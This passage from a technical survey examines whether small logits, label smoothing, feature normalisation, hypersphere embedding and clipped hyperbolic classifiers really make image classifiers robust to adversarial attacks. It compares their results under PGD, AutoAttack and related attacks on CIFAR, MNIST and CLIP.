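| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 3.8 |
| Auto-PGD, targeted | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

These figures are favourable to the defences, because Kanai and colleagues chose the best of five strengths separately for each attack. Even so, the targeted attack reduced all of them to 0.0%. A larger network gave the same result. Nobody seems to have published a test of the bounded logit function with the full AutoAttack, but adding more attacks couldn't raise these scores.

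Kanai and colleagues argue from the gains under Square Attack that small logits do more than hide gradients, and that such defences can still help against attackers who can't see inside the network. But the targeted results show that adversarial images exist within the budget for essentially every test image, so the 31.7% under Square Attack means only that 5,000 random queries often failed to find one.

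Some of the gain did remain on MNIST at ε = 0.15. A network with four convolutional layers and the bounded logit function kept 75.8% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 38.6% under the targeted version. The ordinary network kept 31.6% and 27.7%. However, this ε is half the usual value for MNIST, and each attack had only five restarts.

### Stronger attacks on squeezing and smoothing

Two years earlier, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) showed in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* how much the number of restarts can matter. They trained networks with logit squeezing and Gaussian noise, then attacked them with PGD at its default settings, with more and larger steps, and finally with many random starting points (10,000 on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10). The budget was 0.3 on MNIST and 16/255 on CIFAR-10, where 8/255 is usual. The table gives accuracies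 in percent.

| Network | Default PGD | More and larger steps | Many restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, squeezing | 70.6 | 39.0 | 5.0 |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 95.2 | 92.7 | 88.0 |
| CIFAR-10, squeezing | 27.0 | 7.0 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.0 | 7.6 | 6.7 |

With default PGD, squeezing looked better than adversarial training on CIFAR-10, but stronger attacks reversed the order. When Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images, they found distorted surfaces that can have many local peaks, where PGD gets stuck. They concluded that squeezing makes adversarial images harder to find without making the network robust. The squeezed MNIST network still had 54.1% accuracy under SPSA, so good results under SPSA, such as those of Kanai and colleagues, are weak evidence of robustness.

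Because weak attacks can make a network look more robust than it is, Shafahi and colleagues tested one of their logit-squeezed CIFAR-10 networks further. Nine random restarts lowered its accuracy only from 52.3% to 49.9%, but 1,000 steps of PGD lowered it to 40.9%. They acknowledged that the network was less robust to such attacks than an adversarially trained one.

Label smoothing is just as fragile. Fu and colleagues trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with label smoothing (α = 0.9) and compared it with standard adversarial training at ε = 8/255. The multi-targeted attack in their tests restarts with a different target class each time. Output Diversified Initialization (ODI) chooses starting points that produce very different outputs.

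| Attack | Adversarial training | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 52.3 | 64.0 |
| PGD, 20 smaller steps | 51.2 | 74.8 |
| Multi-targeted | 50.3 | 25.0 |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 49.4 | 6.9 |
| ODI | 49.1 | 0.15 |

The smoothed network appeared more robust under 20 small steps than under 10 larger ones, which suggests that PGD was getting stuck. The better attacks barely affected the adversarially trained network but reduced the smoothed network's accuracy to almost zero.

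### Why small logits mislead an attack

Small logits can mislead an untargeted attack because of how cross-entropy combines the wrong classes. The cross-entropy gradient given earlier can be rewritten as

∇ₓL = Σ pᵢ(∇ₓsᵢ − ∇ₓs_y),

summed over the wrong classes. Each term points towards one wrong class, with that class's probability as its weight. When the logits are large, the strongest rival usually has most of the weight, so the attack heads towards it. When they are small, the weights are nearly equal and the attack heads towards an average of all the wrong classes.

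Suppose brightening a pixel raises the logit of one wrong class by 1, lowers that of another by 1 and affects no others. If an attack weights the two classes equally, these effects cancel and it doesn't change the pixel, even though changing it in either direction might help reach a boundary. A targeted attack avoids this by aiming for a single class throughout. Smoothing and the bounded logit function make the problem worse, because both train all the wrong logits towards the same value. But Auto-PGD with cross-entropy also broke the smoothed network of Fu and colleagues. They attribute this to the attack's larger steps, so averaging over the wrong classes is only part of the explanation.

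A network can show this kind of apparent robustness without small logits. In *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax*, Xuan, Yang and Li (2025) divided the logits by a temperature during training but not during testing, which would normally make the test logits larger. A CIFAR-10 network trained at a temperature of 100 kept 94.3% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, compared with 0% at a temperature of 1. They found that images lay at similar distances from all the wrong classes in feature space, which gave the attack no clear direction. They concede that the network doesn't resist targeted attacks.

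In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of scale by multiplying the logits of trained text classifiers by a constant, which changes no decisions. They tested a classifier of film reviews against DeepWordBug, which alters individual characters. Accuracy under attack rose from 20.1% to 32.2% when they made the logits very small, and to 65.6% when they made them very large. In both cases the classifier's confidence hardly varied from one input to another, so the attack had little information to guide its changes. Most of the apparent gain disappeared once the attacker rescaled the logits.

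### Small logits in adversarial training

Kanai and colleagues also combined these methods with adversarial training. Against a standard 100-step PGD attack on CIFAR-10, the bounded logit function gave the best results, beating TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's outputs for clean and attacked images. The ranking changed under stronger attacks. The table gives accuracies in percent for the 18-layer network at ε = 8/255.

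| Attack | Adversarial training alone | With squeezing | With smoothing | With bounded logit function | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPSA | 56.6 | 56.8 | 56.6 | 58.7 | 57.4 |
| Square Attack | 54.5 | 55.4 | 55.6 | 53.8 | 55.3 |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 48.6 | 50.8 | 50.5 | 51.5 | 52.6 |
| Auto-PGD, targeted | 46.1 | 47.4 | 47.6 | 46.2 | 49.9 |

The bounded logit function gained 2.9 points under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy but only 0.1 under the targeted version. In a wider network, it scored 0.6 points below adversarial training alone under the targeted attack. Under that same attack, squeezing gained 1.3 points and smoothing gained 1.5 in the smaller network, but in the wider one squeezing lost 0.2 and smoothing gained 0.4. Kanai and colleagues trained each network once per setting, so differences this small could be due to chance.

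They suggest that the function works by lowering the network's Lipschitz constant. In the adversarially trained 18-layer network, it reduced the average ℓ∞ norm of the convolutional layers from 17.1 to 4.4. The TRADES network had a higher average, 13.3, but was more robust to the targeted attack. Tsuzuku and colleagues had also found that restraining the weights alone did little for robustness.

Other results on label smoothing in adversarial training are also discouraging. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) found that smoothing the labels of additional training images reduced robustness. In *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022), a network trained with label smoothing and one-step adversarial training did well under PGD because it masked gradients.

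Attackers can partly correct for small logits by multiplying them by a constant before computing the loss. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that this lowered the accuracy of two adversarial training methods, GAIRAT and MAIL. Against the paper's own method, the scaled attack was still weaker than AutoAttack.

Researchers continue to propose logit penalties as a replacement for adversarial training. *Neural Uncertainty Principle* (2026) starts with a training method that masks parts of the input. Networks trained this way resisted cross-entropy attacks but had almost no accuracy under Auto-PGD with the DLR loss. Adding a penalty on the variance of the logits and a term that encourages consistent outputs substantially raised accuracy under DLR, but lowered it somewhat under cross-entropy. Because the two terms were added together, the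 gain may not come from the logit penalty alone. Good results under DLR can also overstate robustness, because that loss is computed against whichever wrong class currently has the highest logit. The smoothed network of Fu and colleagues kept 74.1% accuracy under PGD with a similar loss, but only 0.15% under ODI.

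## Does normalising features to a sphere help?

Normalisation is the strictest limit on the norm, because it gives every feature vector the same length. It doesn't make a network robust by itself, since CLIP and similar vision-language models normalise their embeddings and can still be attacked successfully. Some researchers claim only that it improves adversarial training. Combining the two raises accuracy under standard PGD by several points, but the gain almost disappears under AutoAttack.

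### How normalisation treats a small change

Let ẑ = z/‖z‖ be the normalised vector, and suppose an attack moves z by a small step d. The length of z then grows by ẑᵀd, the part of the step that points along z. By the quotient rule, ẑ changes by

d/‖z‖ − z(ẑᵀd)/‖z‖² = (d − ẑẑᵀd)/‖z‖,

so the Jacobian is

J = (I − ẑẑᵀ)/‖z‖.

For vectors longer than 1, normalisation has the same Jacobian as clipping at r = 1. Clipping leaves shorter vectors unchanged, but normalisation lengthens them and stretches small steps at right angles to them by the same factor. A step of 0.01 in such a direction grows to 0.02 if z = (0.3, 0.4) and to 0.2 if z = (0.03, 0.04).

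This stretching has no upper limit. The vectors (0.001, 0) and (−0.001, 0) are 0.002 apart, but their normalised versions are 2 apart. Normalisation therefore has no finite Lipschitz constant unless the features stay away from zero. If every feature vector has length at least c > 0, normalising is the same as clipping at c and then dividing by c, so it stretches distances by a factor of at most 1/c. Certifying a normalised network this way therefore requires a lower limit on the length of the raw features as well as an upper limit on the slope of φ.

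The stretching doesn't create a new weakness, because a bias-free head's predicted class doesn't depend on the vector's length, and normalisation leaves angles unchanged. If an attacker can move the raw vector z by at most Lε, and Lε < ‖z‖, they can turn it by at most arcsin(Lε/‖z‖). Short vectors are therefore easier to turn, with or without normalisation.

The Jacobian also affects training. *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?* (2026), a paper on embeddings for search, derives it to explain why networks trained on cosine similarity can't learn to use length. *The Hidden Pitfalls of the Cosine Similarity Loss* (2024) shows that this training can only lengthen the raw embeddings. The gradient is at right angles to z, so a step of length g increases the length from ‖z‖ to √(‖z‖² + g²). *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) illustrates that longer vectors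 receive smaller gradients, because the cosine becomes less steep as the norm grows. Short vectors receive very large gradients. *Additive Margin Softmax for Face Verification* (2018) presents this as an advantage, because low-quality photographs of faces usually have short feature vectors and so affect training more, but it warns that the gradients could explode. Longer raw features make a network harder to attack only if L grows more slowly than they do.

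### The scale factor

If a designer normalises the class weight vectors too, each logit becomes the cosine of the angle between the feature vector and a weight vector. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, which is too narrow a range for cross-entropy. With ten evenly spread weight vectors, a feature vector that points in exactly the same direction as the correct one gets a logit of 1 for that class and −0.11 for each of the others. Softmax then gives the correct class a probability of only 25%.

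Designers therefore multiply the cosines by a scale factor s. *L2-constrained Softmax Loss for Discriminative Face Verification* (2017) does this with a scale layer after the normalisation layer, so that the features lie on a sphere of a chosen radius. With s = 15, the ideal feature vector gives the correct class a score 16.7 higher than any other class, and the loss falls from 1.38 to about 0.0000005.

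The logits can now range from −15 to 15, about as large as those of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. So normalisation with a large s doesn't keep the logits small the way logit squeezing does. The scale factor doesn't change the network's decisions, but it can affect how well an attack works.

### Models that normalise by design

CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, has one encoder for images and another for text, and both produce embeddings in the same space. To classify an image, it compares the image's embedding with those of sentences such as "This is a photo of a dog" and chooses the class with the highest cosine similarity, so all its classifications depend on unit-length vectors. In training, CLIP divides the cosines by a temperature, which is equivalent to multiplying them by s.

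Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, attacked a CLIP model on 14 image datasets with an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255, an eighth of the usual CIFAR-10 budget. They also tested versions whose image encoders had been fine-tuned on attacked images (adversarial fine-tuning). TeCoA matches attacked ImageNet photographs with the text of their correct labels. FARE keeps each attacked image's embedding close to the clean image's. TGA-ZSR uses the label text to guide the network's attention within the image. AdvFLYP, their own method, matches attacked images from the web with their captions. The table gives average accuracies in percent, with AdvFLYP in its best version.

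| Model | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, undefended | 62.0 | 3.1 | 0.05 |
| FARE | 59.5 | 21.9 | 21.0 |
| TeCoA | 51.4 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| TGA-ZSR | 53.3 | 37.9 | 0.07 |
| AdvFLYP | 55.8 | 39.2 | 37.7 |

Undefended CLIP lost nearly all its accuracy at this small budget. TGA-ZSR looked almost as robust as AdvFLYP under PGD but did no better than undefended CLIP under AutoAttack, so PGD can badly overestimate the robustness of normalised models too. At 4/255, the best of the four fine-tuned versions that Xing and colleagues tested kept only 4.2% accuracy under AutoAttack.

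A larger CLIP model was just as fragile. In *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked the model with AutoAttack's two Auto-PGD attacks on 1,000 images from each of 11 datasets. Undefended, it scored 76.4% on clean images and 0.0% on every dataset under attack, with perturbations limited to either 2/255 or 4/255. Four versions fine-tuned on attacked images averaged between 26.5% and 38.9% under attack at 2/255, and between 16.5% and 23.0% at 4/255. In *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025), ten steps of PGD at 4/255 reduced undefended CLIP's accuracy to 0.00% on several datasets.

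Unit norm is therefore not enough for robustness. The undefended and fine-tuned models compare embeddings in the same way, so their difference in robustness must come from the image encoder's weights. Fine-tuning on attacked images doesn't always help. Wang and colleagues trained one version to place each attacked image closer to its own caption than to the least similar caption in the batch. This task was so easy that the network soon had almost nothing left to learn, and its accuracy under attack was 0.2%.

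### Hypersphere embedding

CLIP's failure doesn't rule out that normalisation could make adversarial training more effective, which is what Pang and colleagues claim. Their method, hypersphere embedding, normalises both the features and the class weight vectors and adds a margin m to the training loss:

−log softmax(s · (cos θ − m · 1_y))_y.

Here cos θ is the vector of cosines, and 1_y has a 1 for the correct class y and zeros elsewhere. Suppose an image has a cosine of 0.7 with its correct class and 0.6 with a rival. With m = 0.2, the loss uses 0.5 instead of 0.7, so training keeps turning the feature vector towards the correct class even though the network already classifies the image correctly.

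Pang and colleagues use normalised features and weights both to generate attacks and to train on them, mainly because this should make the attacks more efficient. The correct class's lead over a rival is proportional to ‖z‖ cos θ, where θ is now the angle between z and the difference of the two weight vectors. By the product rule, the attack's gradient has one term from the change in ‖z‖ and another from the change in cos θ. Normalisation removes the first term, which wastes part of the perturbation because changing ‖z‖ can't make the lead negative.

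A two-step PGD attack computed from the usual scores left an ordinary network, trained without normalisation, with 50.4% accuracy. Normalising the features while computing the attack reduced this to 33.8%. Stronger attacks should improve adversarial training, and three-step training with hypersphere embedding did beat seven-step training without it, at least when tested against 20-step PGD.

They also expect normalisation to make better use of attacked images. An ordinary network can keep lowering its loss on easy images by lengthening their features, which leaves less of each update for the hard ones. With normalisation, the network's scores depend on cosines, which can't exceed 1, so easy images soon contribute little and the attacked images dominate training. Normalising the weights addresses a different imbalance. Attacks make the network mistake dogs for cats more often than for planes,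 which pulls some weight vectors back and forth and changes their lengths.

On CIFAR-10, Pang and colleagues used a wide residual network with s = 15 and m = 0.2. They combined their method with standard adversarial training, with TRADES, and with adversarial logit pairing (ALP), which trains the network to give a clean image and its attacked copy similar logits. The table gives accuracies in percent at ε = 0.031. The feature attack targets the feature vector, and FAB is one of AutoAttack's four attacks.

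| Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 500 steps | Feature attack | FAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.8 | 54.0 | 51.6 | 52.4 | 51.2 |
| Standard, hypersphere | 86.2 | 59.4 | 57.6 | 52.9 | 54.5 |
| ALP | 87.2 | 52.3 | 50.1 | 49.6 | 50.5 |
| ALP, hypersphere | 89.9 | 57.7 | 51.8 | 48.6 | 51.9 |
| TRADES | 84.6 | 56.5 | 54.8 | 55.1 | 53.6 |
| TRADES, hypersphere | 84.9 | 62.0 | 60.8 | 58.1 | 53.5 |

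Every method gained more than 5 points under 20 steps of PGD. The changes under the feature attack and FAB were smaller and less consistent, and two of the six were slightly negative.

The method also improved faster forms of adversarial training. In a version that trains on one-step attacks, accuracy under 50 steps of PGD rose from 46.4% to 52.6%, with almost no increase in training time. Replacing each cosine with the negative of the angle raised this to 53.5%. Pang and colleagues made that change because a cosine changes fastest near 90 degrees, so the loss gives the most weight to attacked images near the boundary and less to those pushed well beyond it. On ImageNet, with an attack budget of 4/255, hypersphere embedding raised the accuracy of four networks by 6.7 to 8.5 points, but they tested it there only against PGD.

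### Which part produces the gain

Pang and colleagues also tested the parts separately, with standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and 20 steps of PGD.

| Normalised part | Clean | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.75 | 53.97 |
| Features | 86.43 | 54.46 |
| Class weights | 87.28 | 53.93 |
| Both | 86.20 | 58.95 |
| Both, with margin | 86.19 | 59.36 |

Normalising the features alone gained only half a point, and normalising the weights alone gained nothing. The two together gained 5 points.

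This might mean that training concentrates on angles only when neither length can change, or that the attack became weaker. Pang and colleagues use s in the training loss but not in the network's predictions, which their standard PGD attack uses. With both normalisations, the attack therefore works with logits between −1 and 1. In the cross-entropy gradient, one wrong class can then have at most e² (about 7.4) times the weight of another, so the attack pushes the input towards an average of many classes, a common problem with small logits. If only one length is normalised, the other can still grow and produce large logits.

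Training with a large s can make the problem worse. At s = 15, cosines 0.33 apart give a lead of 5 in the training loss. An attack that omits s uses a lead of only 0.33, which makes the class probabilities nearly equal. This may partly explain how s affects TRADES with hypersphere embedding. At s = 1, accuracy under PGD was 50.3%, 6 points lower than with TRADES alone. It rose to 62.0% at s = 15, then fell to 57.5% at s = 20, where clean accuracy also dropped sharply.

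To check for gradient masking, Pang and colleagues put s and m back into the loss that PGD maximises. This lowered the normalised network's accuracy from 59.4% to 55.3% under 20 steps and from 57.6% to 52.5% under 500 steps. Its advantage over standard adversarial training shrank from more than 5 points to 1.3 and 0.9. With 80 iterations, the advantage was also only 0.3 points under SPSA and 0.8 under NES, two similar attacks that reduce the correct class's lead directly and don't use cross-entropy. For ALP, normalisation lowered accuracy under both attacks.

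### Results under AutoAttack

Pang and colleagues reported 53.2% accuracy under AutoAttack for the same architecture, trained with a different weight decay, but did not report a result for a matching network without normalisation.

*Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) later ran AutoAttack on 17 defended networks, including one trained with hypersphere embedding. That network's accuracy under attack was 51.1%, compared with 44.5% for standard adversarial training, 52.3% for a version that stopped training early to avoid overfitting, and 52.5% for TRADES. The networks came from different training procedures, so these differences don't isolate the effect of normalisation.

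*Improving Adversarial Robustness with Hypersphere Embedding and Angular-Based Regularizations* (Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues, 2023) makes a closer comparison and proposes a new method, Angular-AT, which drops the margin and adds two terms to the loss of a normalised network. The first term is the square of the angle between an attacked image's feature vector and its correct class's weight vector. The second penalises each class weight vector's highest cosine with any other, which pushes the weight vectors apart. The table gives accuracies in percent at ε = 0.031, for a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 and an 18-layer one on CIFAR-100.

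| Training | CIFAR-10, PGD 500 | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, PGD 500 | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 51.8 | 51.8 | 25.4 | 23.9 |
| Standard, hypersphere | 57.5 | 51.7 | 27.9 | 23.6 |
| TRADES | 54.8 | 53.1 | 25.7 | 24.7 |
| TRADES, hypersphere | 60.3 | 52.1 | 28.6 | 24.1 |
| Angular-AT | 63.3 | 52.7 | 31.9 | 25.3 |

In all four comparisons, hypersphere embedding raised accuracy under PGD and slightly lowered it under AutoAttack. Some of the CIFAR-10 baseline figures for PGD are identical to those Pang and colleagues had published, so a single row may combine results from different networks. Even so, the pattern is the same on CIFAR-100 and is consistent with the results of the adaptive attack that Pang and colleagues ran.

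PGD overestimated the robustness of Angular-AT more than that of any other method, by more than 10 points on CIFAR-10. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, Angular-AT was 0.9 points ahead of standard adversarial training but 0.4 points behind TRADES without normalisation. On CIFAR-100, it had the best result, 0.7 points ahead of TRADES.

Fakorede and colleagues also tested the two terms separately on CIFAR-10. The normalised network with neither term was 51.0% accurate under AutoAttack. Penalising the angle to the correct class raised this to 53.1%, but lowered accuracy under PGD from 62.3% to 61.5%. Pushing the weight vectors apart added one point under PGD but only 0.2 points under AutoAttack. The 2.1-point gain came from training the network to keep the angle small on attacked images, not from the bound, since the features had unit length in every version.

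## What does the hyperbolic ball bound, and why are features clipped?

The Poincaré ball keeps the coordinates of every embedding small, but it doesn't limit hyperbolic distance, which a hyperbolic classifier uses to compute its logits. Only clipping limits both. Guo and colleagues introduced clipping at r = 1 because their hyperbolic networks trained badly without it. Clipping raised the networks' accuracy on clean images to about that of ordinary networks.

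### Bounded coordinates, unbounded distances

For a positive number c, the Poincaré ball of curvature −c contains the points x with c‖x‖² < 1, so its radius is 1/√c. The hyperbolic length of a short step at x is its Euclidean length times the conformal factor

λ = 2/(1 − c‖x‖²).

With c = 1, this factor is 2 at the centre, 10.5 at ‖x‖ = 0.9 and 100.5 at ‖x‖ = 0.99. Adding up short steps along a radius gives the distance from the centre,

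d(0, x) = (2/√c) artanh(√c‖x‖),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh and grows without limit as its input approaches 1. With c = 1, the distance between any two points is

d(x, y) = arcosh(1 + 2‖x − y‖² / ((1 − ‖x‖²)(1 − ‖y‖²))).

The exponential map at the origin carries an ordinary feature vector v into the ball:

exp₀(v) = tanh(√c‖v‖) · v/(√c‖v‖).

The resulting point has Euclidean length tanh(√c‖v‖)/√c. In the formula for d(0, x), artanh then undoes tanh and √c cancels, which leaves

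d(0, exp₀(v)) = 2‖v‖.

The map places a feature vector of length 5 at a hyperbolic distance of 10 from the centre, and one of length 15 at a distance of 30, whatever the curvature. With c = 1, both points have a Euclidean length just below 1. Clipping feature vectors to a maximum length of r before the map limits the embeddings' Euclidean length to tanh(√c r)/√c and their hyperbolic distance from the centre to 2r, so no two embeddings can be more than 4r apart.

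The distance matters because each class's logit is a positive weight times the signed hyperbolic distance from the embedding to that class's hyperplane. In the ball, a hyperplane is a surface that meets the edge at right angles, and it is curved unless it passes through the centre. If v points straight away from a hyperplane through the centre, each extra unit of v's length adds 2 to the distance, without limit, so the ball alone doesn't bound the logits. With clipping, the distance to a hyperplane can't exceed 2r plus the hyperplane's distance from the centre, so the logits are bounded for any fixed classifier.

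Some published versions of these formulas contain small errors. Guo and colleagues define the ball by c‖x‖ < 1, without the square. This makes no difference at c = 1, but at c = 0.25 it gives a radius of 4 instead of 2. *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Klein, Lang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the inner product of two steps by λ instead of λ². *Balanced Hyperbolic Embeddings Are Natural Out-of-Distribution Detectors* (Kasarla, van Spengler and Mettes, 2025) gives the ball, the distance and the map at the origin correctly, but uses λ for the square of the usual factor, which doesn't fit its more general version of the map.

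### Why training stalls near the edge

A larger lead always lowers the cross-entropy loss, so training pushes embeddings away from the hyperplanes and towards the edge of the ball. Guo and colleagues observed this in a small convolutional network that mapped MNIST digits into a two-dimensional ball. The embeddings of six sampled digits started near the centre and moved to the edge. By the end of training the gradient had vanished, although the training loss was rising slightly.

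They blame the Riemannian gradient, which takes the ball's geometry into account. It equals the ordinary gradient divided by λ², so for c = 1 it contains the factor

(1 − ‖x‖²)²/4.

This factor is 0.25 at the centre and approaches zero at the edge. In Guo and colleagues' derivation, the shrunken gradient passes back to the ordinary layers, which stop learning however large the loss is. Clipping at r = 1 keeps embeddings within a radius of tanh(1), or 0.76, where the factor is at least 0.044. At r = 15, their baseline setting, the factor can fall to 3.5 × 10⁻²⁶.

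Mishne, Wan and colleagues (2022), in *The Numerical Stability of Hyperbolic Representation Learning*, call this explanation "only half of the story". A Riemannian calculation must also multiply by λ² when passing from the ball back to ordinary vectors, which cancels the division. This leaves the ordinary gradient at x multiplied by the Jacobian of the exponential map, just as in ordinary backpropagation.

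That Jacobian has two slopes, one radial and one angular. Lengthening v by a small amount h lengthens its image by h · sech²(√c‖v‖), so the radial slope is sech²(√c‖v‖), where sech² is 1 − tanh², the derivative of tanh. A small step h at right angles to v turns it by h/‖v‖ radians. The image turns by the same angle at a radius of tanh(√c‖v‖)/√c, so the angular slope is tanh(√c‖v‖)/(√c‖v‖). The full matrix that Klein and colleagues derive has the same two slopes. Guo and colleagues instead give a single number, the radial slope plus twice the angular one, which isn't the Jacobian. The table gives the values for c = 1.

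| Length of v | Hyperbolic distance | Riemannian factor | Radial slope | Angular slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.044 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.0012 | 0.071 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 10 | 8.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.00018 | 0.20 |
| 15 | 30 | 3.5 × 10⁻²⁶ | 3.7 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.067 |

An attack on the input uses ordinary backpropagation, so the map's radial and angular slopes scale its gradient, but the Riemannian factor does not unless the software inserts it. For long vectors, the map removes nearly all of a radial step but leaves more of an angular one, about 7% at length 15.

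The radial step isn't lost either, because the classifier converts coordinates back into distances, with a slope that grows towards the edge. If v points straight away from a hyperplane through the centre, its distance from the hyperplane is 2‖v‖, so the combined slope is 2 at every length. In exact arithmetic, neither training nor an attack loses this gradient.

Limited numerical precision can remove the radial gradient, however. At length 15, a radial slope of 3.7 × 10⁻¹³ has to cancel against a conformal factor λ of 5.3 × 10¹². In 32-bit arithmetic, the embedding rounds to the edge of the ball, where 1 − ‖x‖² is zero and λ is infinite. Programmers leave a small margin at the edge to avoid dividing by zero, but this fixes the point's distance from the centre and so removes the radial gradient. This is one way an unclipped hyperbolic network could mask its gradient.

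Clipping removes the radial part of any step beyond r, so it doesn't restore the radial gradient. It also lowers the angular slope, for example from 0.20 to 0.15 when a vector of length 5 is clipped at r = 1. Clipping must therefore help in some other way. It keeps embeddings where the arithmetic is accurate and the classifier's slopes are moderate. In software that multiplies by the Riemannian factor, it also keeps that factor well above zero. The factor does apply to the classifier's hyperbolic parameters, which Guo and colleagues trained with Riemannian gradient descent, but clipping the features doesn't directly limit those parameters.

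### What clipping does for clean accuracy

Guo and colleagues compared a Euclidean network, a hyperbolic baseline clipped at r = 15 and a hyperbolic network clipped at r = 1. They used a small convolutional network for MNIST, a wide residual network for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and an 18-layer residual network for ImageNet. The table gives clean accuracies in percent, averaged over five runs except on ImageNet.

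| Dataset | Euclidean | Hyperbolic, r = 15 | Clipped hyperbolic, r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.12 | 94.42 | 99.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.81 | 88.82 | 94.76 |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.24 | 72.26 | 75.88 |
| ImageNet | 69.82 | 65.74 | 68.45 |

Clipping at r = 1 closed almost all of the six-point gap between the hyperbolic baseline and the Euclidean network on CIFAR-10, and about two thirds of a four-point gap on ImageNet. The clipped hyperbolic network didn't beat the Euclidean one on any of the four datasets.

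Hyperbolic networks had a clearer advantage when there were few training examples. In one test, each network had to tell five bird species apart after seeing one photograph of each. The Euclidean network scored 51.3%, the hyperbolic one 61.2% and the clipped hyperbolic one 64.7%, so most of the gain came from hyperbolic geometry rather than clipping. Clipped networks also did much better than Euclidean ones on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 when the feature vector had very few dimensions.

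In *Supplementary for Clipped Hyperbolic Classifiers Are Super-Hyperbolic Classifiers*, Guo, Wang and colleagues varied r from 0.2 to 2.0 on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with five runs for each value. Accuracy was highest in the middle of the range and changed little around its peak. They suggest that a small r leaves too little room to separate the classes, which hurts accuracy most on the harder datasets, and that a large r makes the gradient vanish. But at r = 2 the map's radial slope is at least 0.07 and its angular slope is at least 0.48. The gradients are therefore weaker than at r = 1, but far too large for a computer to round to zero.

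Instead of clipping, Guo and colleagues also tried adding a penalty to the loss, β‖x‖², which grows with the length of the embedding x in the ball. β sets the penalty's strength. The penalty raised accuracy from 88.82% to 92.71% on CIFAR-10 and from 72.26% to 73.34% on CIFAR-100, while clipping reached 94.76% and 75.88%. They explain that the penalty is hard to balance against cross-entropy because, once cross-entropy is small, training concentrates on shrinking the embeddings, which eventually hurts accuracy.

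The shape of the penalty, ‖x‖², may also be a problem. When c = 1, ‖x‖ is below 1, so the penalty is too, and it rises by less than 0.0002 as the feature vector grows from length 5 to length 15. So the penalty has almost no gradient near the edge of the ball, where embeddings most need pulling back.

Another alternative was to divide the logits by a temperature below 1. This makes the logits larger at any given distance, so training pushes embeddings outwards less. It worked nearly as well as clipping with two-dimensional features and a carefully chosen temperature, but much worse with 64 dimensions.

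Guo and colleagues argue that a ball clipped at r = 1 is still noticeably curved. Their example is two points inside the clipped region, (0.5, 0.55) and (0.3, −0.6), whose Euclidean distance is 1.17 and whose hyperbolic distance is 3.18. This comparison exaggerates the effect of curvature, because the conformal factor is already 2 at the centre. Doubling the Euclidean distance to account for this gives 2.33, so curvature adds about 36%.

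Their other evidence is stronger. The angles of a triangle formed by those two points and (−0.1, 0.1) add up to about 122 degrees, whereas in flat space they would add up to 180. They also embedded a hierarchy of English nouns in ten dimensions and measured how well the embedding recovered the links between the nouns. The mean average precision was 0.059 in Euclidean space, 0.851 in hyperbolic space and 0.860 in clipped hyperbolic space.

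### Numerical limits of two hyperbolic models

The ball's bounded coordinates are a feature of one way of describing hyperbolic space. The Lorentz model, also called the hyperboloid, describes the same space with one extra coordinate. Its points satisfy

−x₀² + x₁² + … + xₙ² = −1, with x₀ > 0.

The ball and Lorentz models give the same hyperbolic distances, but only the ball model bounds the coordinates. In the Lorentz model, a point 19 units from the origin has an x₀ of about 89 million.

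Mishne and colleagues calculated how far from the origin each model works in 64-bit arithmetic. In the ball, points more than about 38 units away round to the edge, which makes later hyperbolic operations impossible. In the Lorentz model, the computer can no longer check the defining equation beyond about 19 units, because subtracting 1 from a number as large as x₀² has no effect. This limit is less strict because the other coordinates remain usable.

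The baseline's setting of r = 15 allows distances of up to 30. That is within the ball's 64-bit limit but more than twice the 32-bit limit of about 14 given in the hyperbolix library's documentation. If Guo and colleagues trained in 32-bit arithmetic, which is common, rounding may have caused part of the baseline's poor accuracy.

*sHGCN* seems to contradict the claim that the Lorentz model has half the range, because it gives the same 16-bit limit for both models, a feature vector of length 5. The apparent contradiction comes from the exponential maps. The usual map into the ball sends a vector v to a distance of 2‖v‖ from the origin, while the Lorentz map sends it to a distance of ‖v‖, so the same limit on vector length allows only half the distance in the Lorentz model. Mishne and colleagues warn that this factor of 2 can make comparisons between the models unfair, and they halve the vector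 before mapping it into the ball.

Training can't necessarily use the extra room in the ball. Mishne and colleagues considered the case where the points are the parameters, so the Riemannian factor applies. At a Euclidean distance of 10⁻⁸ from the edge, one training step changes a coordinate by about 10⁻¹⁶, which is about the rounding error for a number close to 1, so the point stops moving. This happens at a hyperbolic distance of about 19 from the centre, halfway to the limit.

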